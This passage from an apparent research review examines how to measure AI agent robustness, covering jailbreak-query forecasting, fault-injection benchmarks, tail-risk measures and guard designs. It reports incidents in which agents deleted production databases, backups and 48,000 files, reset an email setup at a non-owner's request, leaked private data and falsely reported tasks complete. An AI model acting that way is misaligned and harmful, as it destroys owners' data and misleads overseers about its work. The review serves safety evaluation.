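Their main test used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract a particular piece of information. The researchers then forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

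The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. The rest must have been off by a factor of more than 100 on average, and a developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts those will be. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For safety, it is better for a forecast to be too high than too low.

Jones and colleagues also tried prompts not meant as attacks. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave each assistant multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek power or avoid being shut down. On average, the forecast probability of the bad answer under the worst set of instructions was within five percentage points of the true probability. The forecast was off by 14 points when no instructions in the test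 set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most needed. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much simpler than acting with real tools.

### Kinds of query missing from the sample

All these forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

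The forecast can be wrong for three reasons. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually makes it slightly too high. If the true curve bends away from the straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query that occurs in use, the forecast is too low, possibly by a lot. This probably explains part of the difference from the results of Jones and colleagues, who generated all their queries about each substance by giving one model the same instructions, so the queries were presumably more alike than real users' prompts.

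*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries after splitting 7,725 queries into a test set and a simulated deployment. The 7,725 queries consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. If paraphrases of the same query ended up in both sets, the simulated deployment contained hardly anything new, and the forecasts could be less reliable for queries that differ more from the test set.

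One remedy is to search for the rare cases and then estimate how common they are, as the traffic tests for self-driving cars do. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this type of method to find prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources and to estimate their probability under a fixed distribution of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. They trained the model so that its worst cases follow the straight line more closely, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 for an agent in a simple grid world and about 60 for a language model guarding a password.

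None of these methods can forecast how well an attacker who is still adapting will do. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not change their queries in response to the model, and they leave changes in the type of query to future work. A forecast based on ordinary emails would not predict what an agent will do with the first planted instruction it reads, just as KataGo's results in everyday games would not predict its losses to adversarial opponents.

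## Everyday faults in agent tests and in real incidents

Most of the problems an agent runs into are everyday faults rather than attacks, such as a search that times out, a user who forgets to mention a date, or outdated instructions for a tool. Several evaluations from 2026 simulate such faults, and together they suggest that agents usually cope with faults that produce an error message but often fail to notice those that don't.

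The tests are less realistic than they look. Researchers or language models made up most of the faults, the fault rates are assumptions, and the scores mostly measure failed tasks rather than damage. In the best-known accidents of 2025 and 2026, agents deleted databases and files while their tools were apparently working normally.

### Timeouts and rewordings

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks whose answers earlier researchers had checked. The agents did every task normally and then again under three kinds of change:

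- tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors;
- new formats for the same data, for example 2:00 PM in place of 14:00:00;
- rewordings of the request by GPT-4o, with typos and abbreviations like "pls".

The score for each kind of change is the success rate under the change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that completes 60% of tasks normally and 54% with tool faults scores 0.9.

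Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and new formats, but the scores for rewording varied a lot. Rewording did little harm to most of the leading models on τ-bench, but it harmed several a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so it can misread a request slightly and still do the right thing. On the open web, a slight misreading can lead to a completely different search.

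Agents may have scored high on tool faults partly because few faults reached them. Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, but in the published pseudocode, the program that injects the fault retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2%, of calls. If the real code works the same way, a task with ten tool calls has a 19% chance of showing the agent at least one error, compared with 89% if there were no retries.

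Most of the faults were also easy to recognise. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections made up 90% of them, and an agent can see from any of these that something went wrong. Another 5% of the faults, or about one call in 1,000, returned truncated data, which an agent could mistake for a complete answer.

*ReliabilityBench* varies the amount of rewording as well as the rate of tool failures. Its light level swaps in synonyms and reorders the user's requirements. Its medium level adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-request corrections. On 20 invented tasks, such as booking a flight or handling a support ticket, agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording (5 failures in 160) and 88.1% at the medium level (19 failures in 160). Half of the runs at each level had tool faults.

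In a separate test of individual faults, success was lowest with rate limits (93.75%) and highest with timeouts (98.75%). With 80 runs per fault, that is five failures against one, which could easily be chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because an agent can retry at once after a timeout but has to wait after hitting a rate limit, and some agents abandoned the task instead. Both models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

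The study also compared two agent designs. A simple one recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met, while one that reflects on its failures before trying again recovered from 35 of 52, so extra reasoning after a fault did not seem to help these agents.

### Information that is missing, redundant or wrong

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, published in October, disturbed the information that an agent works from. They combined four sources of information with three kinds of defect, which gives twelve kinds of disturbance. These are their examples for an agent that maintains software, slightly simplified:

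| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | leaves out a required setting | adds an old, unrelated request | names the wrong version of the code |
| Procedures | omit a required approval | include an obsolete workflow | say to merge code before testing it |
| Earlier conversation | lacks an error message needed for diagnosis | includes talk about another project | links a setting to the wrong module |
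| Tool descriptions | hide a required input | list the same tool under several names | misspell a tool's name |

The tests covered ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon has long tasks in ordinary software applications. Each model did every task once undisturbed and once with each of 12 kinds of disturbance, so there were 300 disturbed runs per model on each benchmark.

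All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | APEX-Agents, undisturbed score | Loss | Toolathlon, undisturbed score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
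| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |

The two DeepSeek models had similar undisturbed scores on APEX-Agents, but disturbances lowered V4-Flash's score more than ten times as much as V4-Pro's. On Toolathlon, the two models lost about the same amount. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss of all ten models on APEX-Agents but only the sixth smallest on Toolathlon. A developer therefore can't reliably judge a model's robustness from its ordinary score or from its robustness in a different kind of work.

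Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, because Xu and colleagues ran each case only once. On Toolathlon, GLM-5.2 completed four of the 25 undisturbed tasks and Qwen3.8-Max completed three. Both then succeeded in 7.1% of disturbed runs, which gives losses of 55.6% and 40.8%. The whole difference between those losses comes from the one extra undisturbed task that GLM-5.2 completed. The gap between the DeepSeek models on APEX-Agents is far too large to be explained by this kind of noise.

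The most harmful kind of disturbance also depended on the benchmark. On Toolathlon, leaving something out of the user's request did by far the most damage, although the agent could have asked for the missing information. Changes to the procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, where the damage was spread more evenly. These breakdowns cover only the five models with complete results.

### Faults without an error message

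A false description of a tool may do more harm than removing the tool. Xu and colleagues looked at 67 changes to the tools available to the model Hunyuan-3-High. In one, they rewrote a file reader's description to say falsely that it could open only certain types of file. False descriptions lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding one that didn't exist.

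The proposed explanation is that an agent soon discovers a missing tool, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error. This is convincing, but the numbers are small. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four successes in 19 cases, and removing a tool led to one fewer success in 19.

They also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after succeeding on the undisturbed task. In 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 it carried a corrupted value through to its answer. Nobody repeated the undisturbed runs, so a few of these failures might have happened anyway.

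In one example, a company valued at 17.1 times its earnings buys a business for 4.5 times that business's earnings of $466 million. The agent had to calculate the value this adds, which is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a presentation the agent could open. The agent didn't look for it or ask, and reported 4.5 × 466 = $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

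Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, also found that tool faults can be very damaging. They disturbed either the user's messages or the tools' responses in a successor to τ-bench. Average success across all the models in their results fell from 64% to 56% with disturbed messages and to 42% with disturbed tool responses.

This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues, who found that tool faults did little harm and rewording did more, but the two groups mean different things by a tool fault. The tool responses in *AgentNoiseBench* could contain false facts or misleading content, which an agent can't fix by retrying. A developer who read only the results on timeouts would spend too little effort on checking what tools return.

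### What makes an error model realistic

The word "realistic" can describe the kinds of fault in a test, the individual faults, or how often and when they occur. A test can be realistic in one of these respects and artificial in the others.

*AgentNoiseBench* takes its kinds of fault from real life. Wang and colleagues went through large-scale logs of people using agents and picked out problems that were both common and costly. But they then made the individual faults as harmful as they could. A language model G writes the disturbed version of each message or tool response x, following instructions θ. The researchers adjusted θ to do the most harm to a strong reference agent:

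maximise loss(reference agent, G(x; θ)) subject to the task remaining solvable

This test is an adversarial search within a realistic set of faults. Users give ambiguous instructions, but rarely the most damaging ones, so the test probably overstates the harm from a typical unclear message.

The edits in *AgentPerturb* are partly adversarial too. *AgentPerturb* instructs the model that writes them to produce a version that "a careless agent follows" while a careful agent notices something is off. It also forbids phrases such as "I think" and "double-check". People who are unsure of a date often say so, which gives an agent a reason to check it, so a test without such hints is harder in this respect than ordinary work.

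None of the four evaluations bases its overall score on measured frequencies of disturbances. Xu and colleagues give every kind of disturbance equal weight, and *ReliabilityBench* assumes that 17.5% of tool calls fail at its medium level. The assumed frequencies can change which agent looks better. Suppose agent A fails 40% of the time when the user leaves something out and never when a tool description is false, while agent B fails 10% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. With equal weights, A fails 20% of the time and B 35%. If omissions are nine times as common as false descriptions, A fails 36% of the time and B 15%.

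Rabanser and colleagues explain that nobody has a standard set of fault frequencies because engineers usually define reliability for a known range of tasks and conditions, whereas an agent may meet any web page, tool or request. No one set can fit all agents, but a company can still log how often its own agent's tools fail, or how often its customers leave out an order number, and weight its tests accordingly.

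The tool-fault tests draw each fault independently, but real faults often occur together, such as when a service goes down for an hour. Suppose 20% of calls fail and an agent makes up to four attempts. If the failures are independent, all four attempts fail 0.16% of the time. If they come from long outages that cover 20% of the day, all four attempts fail almost 20% of the time. Tests with independent faults can therefore underestimate how often every attempt fails by a factor of more than 100.

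Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also keep only disturbances that leave the task solvable. This makes sense for measuring success, since otherwise a failure might not be the agent's fault. But it excludes situations in which the agent should give up, and those may be where an agent that keeps trying to finish does the most harm.

### Lost success and actual harm

Success rates can hide harm here, as they can with methods for repairing failed runs. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A test that checked only whether the goods had been ordered would have counted this as a success.

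Many automatic checks have this weakness. *ReliabilityBench* grades a flight booking by checking that the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name, so an agent that also cancelled another passenger's reservation would pass. τ-bench would fail that agent because it compares the final database with the correct one, but it would give the same score to an agent that did nothing.

Rabanser and colleagues do rate harm separately, using GPT-4o to look for broken rules in the record of each run. But their scale puts minor and severe violations close together. The worst violation in a task counts as 0.25 if it is minor and 1 if it is severe. Four tasks with minor violations therefore count as much as one in which the agent irreversibly destroys data, though few companies would consider them equally harmful.

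### Four cases of deleted data

The following incidents show what the error and the agent's access looked like in practice. The published accounts omit many details, so any judgement about the incidents is tentative.

In 2025, an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live database that a business depends on. Rabanser and colleagues note that the assistant had been instructed not to do this. It must still have had the technical ability to delete the database, so the instructions were the only safeguard.

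*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported in April that the programming agent Cursor had erased a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identified the company as a startup called PocketOS. During a routine task, the agent found a key in the code, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database and its backups. The agent therefore had far more access than the task required.

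In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. This closely resembles state C in the invented example, where the command that deletes the company's main database looks almost the same as the right one.

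A programming agent also deleted 48,000 files in an incident reported in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and reports that the deletion allegedly took 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that a junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to a different one, so deleting what seems to be a small folder can erase the contents of another. The agent evidently had permission to delete files well outside the folder it was cleaning up.

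### Which tests would have given a warning

Nobody is known to have run any of these tests on the agents beforehand, so the table is a judgement in hindsight:

| Incident | Random tool failures | Search for the worst action within reach | Simulated everyday mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | no | yes | only with many runs |
| PocketOS | no | yes, if the search covered stray keys | only if the test code contained a working key |
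| Claude Opus 5 | no | yes | yes, if the test made the two databases easy to confuse |
| Claude Code | no | yes | only if the test folders contained a junction |

Testing with random tool failures would not have revealed the danger in any of the four situations, because nothing in the reports suggests that a tool timed out or returned an error. Testing with random actions might have revealed more, since an agent that picks commands at random from a list will eventually delete something important. But the tester would have to put the destructive command on the list, and anyone who thought to include it would already know about the danger.

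A tester who looked for the worst action within the agent's reach would have flagged every case without any theory of how agents make mistakes. If an agent can delete the production database, the worst loss is the database. If it can also delete the backups, as at PocketOS, the loss is permanent. The tester there would have had to search for everything the agent could reach, because a list of deliberately granted permissions might not have included the key.

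This worst-case test indicates the same danger at nearly every step, because an agent with unrestricted rights is always one command away from disaster. A supervisor therefore can't use the score to decide when to watch the agent, but it is much more useful for deciding what access to take away. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased months of work on a finished season. Limiting the agent's access would have helped whatever the mistake was.

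Simulated mistakes could have given a more specific warning about the Claude Opus 5 incident. One of the twelve disturbances in *AgentPerturb* is incorrect details from an earlier conversation. A tester could use it to swap the names of the test and production databases, then check whether the agent verifies which database it is connected to before deleting anything. The Claude Code incident resembles a false tool description, because the command ran without an error but did something other than what the agent seems to have expected. However, an engineer would have to think of junctions before they could simulate it.

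In the Replit case, Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have revealed the weakness before release. They suggest testing whether an instruction not to delete the database still works when the tester rewords it or changes the task. This is a good test, but it needs many runs. On τ-bench, their ordinary runs covered 26 tasks five times per model. If an agent breaks the rule in one session out of 1,000, that many runs would have only a 12% chance of catching it.

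### Two weeks in a laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides fuller records of a set of staged incidents. In February 2026, the team set up agents using OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and ran them on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them fail. The study aimed to show that serious failures can happen, so its results don't show how often they would.

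In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner sent it a made-up password by email and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When she kept asking, it suggested resetting its whole email setup, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. It lost access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

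Neither random tool failures nor most rewordings would have led to this. The closest simulated fault is a missing tool, but a benchmark that keeps only solvable tasks would probably have discarded the case, since the agent had no proper way to do what she asked. The case also shows a weakness in confirmation requests. The agent asked before taking a destructive step, but it asked the person who wanted the step rather than the owner, who would suffer the consequences.

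Two other cases involved private data. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be short of time. Another refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the full email. Shapira and colleagues found these failures by behaving like attackers, though a rewording test might also have found the second. Testers usually reword tasks that the agent should carry out, but they could just as easily reword requests that it should refuse and count how often rewording makes it comply.

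Some failures followed simple instructions and involved no deception. When a researcher asked an agent to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch for the file becoming stale, the agent started two background programs that would run forever and said the set-up was complete. An agent told to check email and reply when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered. A benchmark that checked only whether the monitoring worked or the first reply went out would have scored both as successes. A tester would have to look at the machine again some time after the task had ended to notice the problem.

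Agents can also take harmful actions that are purposeful and coordinated, as the evaluator METR found in an August 2026 investigation. Faults that occur independently in each tool call don't represent such actions.

### From incidents to frequencies

Incident reports are the most obvious source for a realistic-error model, because the mistakes in them happened. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security software, so it has an interest in a high count. Even an accurate count would not give a rate, since nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without damage over the same period.

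News reports are also a biased sample because they cover agents that delete a database but not agents that pick the wrong database and stop before deleting it. Such near misses also reveal fragile situations, and they are probably much more common.

Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written largely by the same researchers as the 15-model study, recommends incident reporting modelled on aviation, where staff can file structured reports anonymously. Calculating incident rates from these reports would also require companies to publish how much their agents are used.

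Testing alone is unlikely to provide these figures. Princeton CITP estimates that agents working on their own in critical infrastructure would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable. By the 3/n rule, confirming that level of reliability takes between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure. The runs must also contain the same mix of faults as real use.

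## Why the three measures disagree, and measures that lie between them

Testers rarely know how often real errors occur, so they often have to judge a situation from a random score or a worst-case score alone. Simple mathematics shows how much they can infer about the realistic loss from either score. If an agent chooses among ten actions, a random test of one step can understate the realistic loss by at most a factor of ten, but if the agent writes free text, there is practically no limit to how much the test can understate it.

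### Bounds on the realistic loss

Take a fixed set of perturbations, each with an expected loss L(d) in a given state. However a tester weights these losses, their average can't exceed the largest of them:

average loss ≤ worst-case loss

Test results can still appear to break this rule. The search may have missed the worst perturbation, or the real errors may lie outside the set it covered, like the changes in brightness that harmed some Atari agents more than optimised attacks did.

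The rule provides an easy check on a search. If random perturbations do more harm on average than the "worst" one found in the same set, the search has failed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a similar warning sign, where a defence seems to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. A perfect search could not produce this result, because the stronger attacker can copy the weaker one. They count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than reported. Searches on language models have the same problem. In *CART* (2026), an adaptive search found weaknesses that replaying stored prompts tended to miss.

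A random score also limits the realistic loss, but less tightly. Let p(d) be the probability of a perturbation in use and q(d) its probability in the random test. Let M be the largest value of p(d)/q(d). If no loss is negative, then

realistic loss = Σ p(d) L(d) = Σ [p(d)/q(d)] × q(d) L(d) ≤ M × random loss

Importance sampling uses the same ratio to correct a crash rate, but it needs the ratio for every crash, while this bound needs only the maximum.

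With ten equally likely actions, q(d) is 0.1 and p(d) is at most 1, so M is at most 10. State B of the invented example has a random score of 10, so its realistic loss can't exceed 100. It would reach 100 only if the agent always chose the ruinous action. The bound is much tighter if the tester knows that the agent rarely chooses harmful actions. Harmless actions add nothing to the sum, so M only has to cover the harmful ones. If the agent chooses each harmful action at most 2% of the time, M is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, and the realistic loss is at most a fifth of the random loss.

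The bound fails if some losses are negative. Suppose an agent in trouble has two options, one that gains 90 and one that loses 90. The random average is zero, but an agent that always picks the wrong option loses 90. True criticality can be negative for the same reason, so a tester can't apply the bound when a random move might rescue the agent.

M also grows quickly with the number of steps. Grushin and colleagues choose a random action at every step, so if there are ten possible actions, each four-step sequence has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and M can be as high as 10,000. For free text, M is too large to be useful. If a command has 20 tokens and each could be any of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so random text would look harmless however dangerous the agent's real mistakes were.

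The realistic loss can be zero however large the worst-case loss is, because an error that never occurs in use adds nothing to the realistic average.

### Random changes in many dimensions

Random changes to images or activations can look harmless for a geometric reason. An image with 10,000 pixel values is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Suppose an agent's decision changes at a flat boundary a distance r from the current image. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length r.

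A random change moves the image mostly parallel to the boundary. A direction in d dimensions has d components whose squares add up to 1, so the average squared component is 1/d and a typical component is about 1/√d. A random change of length t therefore moves the image only about t/√d towards or away from the boundary. If the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length r, a random change needs a length of about r√d to reach it. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 100 times as long.

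Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this result for linear classifiers, which have flat boundaries. The factor of √d holds only roughly for any one random direction. With 10,000 dimensions, √d is 100. If the change can go either way along the chosen line, half of all directions need a change more than about 148 times as long as the best-aimed one, and 5% need a change less than about 51 times as long.

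Repeating the random test hardly helps. A random change ten times as long as the shortest one that crosses the boundary has less than one chance in 10²² of crossing it. A tester could try a million such random changes and find nothing, though an attacker could succeed with a change a tenth as long.

Even a little aiming makes a large difference. If an attacker can search for the best combination of m random directions, the factor falls to √(d/m). Searching 1% of the dimensions gives a factor of 10 instead of 100. Fawzi and colleagues checked this formula on four image classifiers with 1,000 images each. The average length needed was within 10% of the prediction, even when the search covered only 1% of the dimensions.

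The result also holds for curved boundaries if they are nearly flat at the relevant scale. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. For a single random direction in 10,000 dimensions, their theorem requires the ball's radius to be at least 50,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For real networks, they plotted two-dimensional slices instead of measuring this radius, and the boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met. If a harmful region curves around the current image, random changes could reach it much sooner than the formula predicts.

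Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other random noise, such as noise that affects only some pixels. But many real errors are not random in this sense. For example, a change in brightness moves every pixel the same way, so it may point towards the boundary.

Random changes can also do harm simply by being large. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, trained a small language model to shop on a simulated website, and it succeeded 57% of the time. Switching off a random 5% of the channels in its feed-forward blocks lowered this to 12%. Removing 20% of the channels according to an importance score, a common way to reduce the computation a model needs, lowered it to 2%. Such changes affect many channels at once, and an agent that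 takes up to 15 actions per task has many chances to go wrong.

### The average over the worst cases

A tester can use a measure that lies between the average and the worst case. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure used in finance, is the average loss over the worst X% of cases. If X is 100, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as X shrinks, it approaches the worst case.

The fraction can decide which state looks more fragile. These are the scores for states A and B under uniformly random actions:

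| Fraction of cases averaged | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 20 | 100 |
| Worst 20% | 20 | 50 |
| Worst 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Worst 80% | 20 | 12.5 |
| All | 18 | 10 |

In B, the worst tenth contains only the ruinous action. The worst half also includes four harmless actions, so the average is 100/5 = 20. B looks more fragile than A if the fraction is below one half, and less fragile if it is above.

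Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that CVaR equals the expected loss under the worst modelling errors that fit within a given budget. This result can help to choose the fraction. For a single step, the average over the worst tenth is the highest possible realistic loss if no perturbation is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test. A tester whose frequencies could be too low by a factor of M should therefore average over the worst 1/M of cases. This average gives an upper limit on the realistic loss that is at least as tight as M times the random loss, and it also works when some losses are negative. For state A and M = 10, the limit is 20 instead of 180.

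The tester must still choose the distribution of actions from which the fraction is taken. If the tester uses the agent's real error rates instead of uniform random actions, the average loss over the worst 1% of visits is 20 in A and 10 in B, because B's ruinous error happens on only 0.1% of visits. B's average is higher than A's only when the fraction is below 0.5%.

Measuring small fractions also takes a lot of data, since the worst 1% of 1,000 samples is only ten. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of about 100 on average with 100 test queries, and about 22 with 1,000.

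Another option is to choose a number of uses instead of a fraction. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a formula for the chance that at least one of n queries is dangerous, meaning its probability of causing harm is above a chosen threshold. The same formula applies to repeated, independent attack attempts. If one query in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is about 10% for 100 queries and 99% for 5,000. A developer with many users therefore has to consider much rarer queries than one with few.

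### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a different compromise, ignoring a small share of the perturbations and taking the largest loss among the rest. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training. In a simplified problem with a linear classifier, protecting against all but a fixed share of perturbations lowers accuracy by almost nothing when there are many dimensions, while the loss of accuracy from protecting against every one persists.

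This measure can rank states very differently from CVaR. If a tester ignores the worst 20% of random actions, A scores 20 and B scores zero, because B's only harmful action falls within the ignored share. CVaR, the average over that worst 20%, is 20 in A and 50 in B. Ignoring a share of perturbations is risky when the loss in that share could be enormous. Robey and colleagues use CVaR during training, mainly because it is easier to optimise and never lower than their own measure.

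They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range:

| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Images that withstand at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| All but a small share | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

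The new method did best against random changes and lost almost no accuracy on unchanged images, but it gave no protection against an attacker. This fits the geometry, since the harmful changes can make up far less than 1% of the allowed set and still be easy to find with a search. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, makes the same point in a separate section of their paper, where he disagrees with the others. One standard attack computes a single change for each image with a simple formula. These changes make up 0% of the allowed set, yet they fool most undefended models with very high probability.

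### Tail measures for tool-using agents

Researchers have recently begun to use such measures on language-model agents. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built a guard that checks each step before the agent takes it:

1. Sample several possible outcomes of the proposed action.
2. Give each outcome a danger score, using fixed rules and a language model.
3. Average the scores of roughly the worst 5%, giving the most weight to the highest.
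4. Compare the result with what is left of a safety budget for the whole task. If it is too high, reject the action and try another. After several failed tries, stop the task.

They then removed or replaced parts of the guard. These are the attack success rates for agents running on GPT-5.2:

| Version of the guard | Attack in the user's prompt | Attack in a tool's response |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 48.4% | 42.3% |
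| Equal weights within the worst cases | 63.0% | 55.0% |
| Plain average over all outcomes | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| No budget limit | 81.3% | 73.5% |

The plain average was barely better than no limit. Most sampled outcomes are harmless, so a few very dangerous ones hardly raise the average. But a plain average can never exceed the average of the worst cases, so with the same budget it rejects fewer steps. Unless Pan and colleagues also lowered the budget for that version, part of the gap between the two versions comes from a looser threshold. Even the full guard let through more than 40% of attacks in this test.

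*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) deals with uncertain frequencies more directly. An engineer uses labelled examples to measure how often a tool fails, such as a detector that should stop personal data from leaving a company. The method then uses these measurements to compute an upper limit on the probability that the agent breaks a rule. This limit has to allow for failures that occur together. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and nothing else is known, both could fail at once up to 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% if the failures were independent. The method assumes that attackers can't influence the failures, so it doesn't cover someone who writes text to fool the detector.

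Wang, Li and colleagues define a version of robustness to most perturbations for agents. An agent counts as robust if its expected reward J stays close to the average disturbed reward with high probability:

P(J under a perturbation ≥ average J over all perturbations − ε) ≥ 1 − β

They prefer this to requiring the same for every perturbation, which they consider too restrictive in practice. But the comparison is with the average disturbed reward, not the undisturbed one, so an agent that succeeds 57% of the time normally and 2% of the time under every perturbation would count as perfectly robust. A developer who used this definition would also have to check that the average was acceptable.

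The notation for CVaR also varies. For losses, "CVaR at 95%" usually means the average over the worst 5% of cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to rewards and writes the worst 5% as a risk level of 0.05.

### The case for assuming the worst

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the worst case matters even when no opponent is looking for it. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a search can find it much sooner. If a powerful attacker fails to cause any harm, an unforeseen accident probably won't cause any either. This argument depends on the attacker searching well, so they insist that testers design attacks for each defence instead of reusing old ones.

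An AI system can also be the opponent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by FAR.AI, considers a main system that learns from the scores of a helper model. Training rewards the main system for whatever the helper rates highly, including behaviour rated highly by mistake. Even if the helper's errors are very rare in ordinary use, training pushes the main system towards them. FAR.AI considers the risk lower when a system only learns to imitate examples, because it then has no score to exploit.

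Irreversible harm is another common reason the measures disagree. FAR.AI would tolerate an attacker who permanently tricks AI systems into giving up 10% more in a trade, or who temporarily diverts most of their resources. It would not tolerate catastrophic harm, which no later success can make up for. If an agent has a 0.1% chance per visit of destroying something irreplaceable, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 visits.

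Buck Shlegeris warns in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often confuse the different reasons for assuming the worst, which leads to mistakes. An opponent can make a rare error common, so its past frequency is no longer a good guide. Irreversibility, by contrast, doesn't change how often an error happens. It is a reason to count the full loss and to consider many visits together, but not to treat a one-in-a-billion accident like a one-in-a-hundred one. A commenter on the post adds that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than realistic cases, which is a good reason to start with it but not evidence that it will happen.

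### The case against, and some replies

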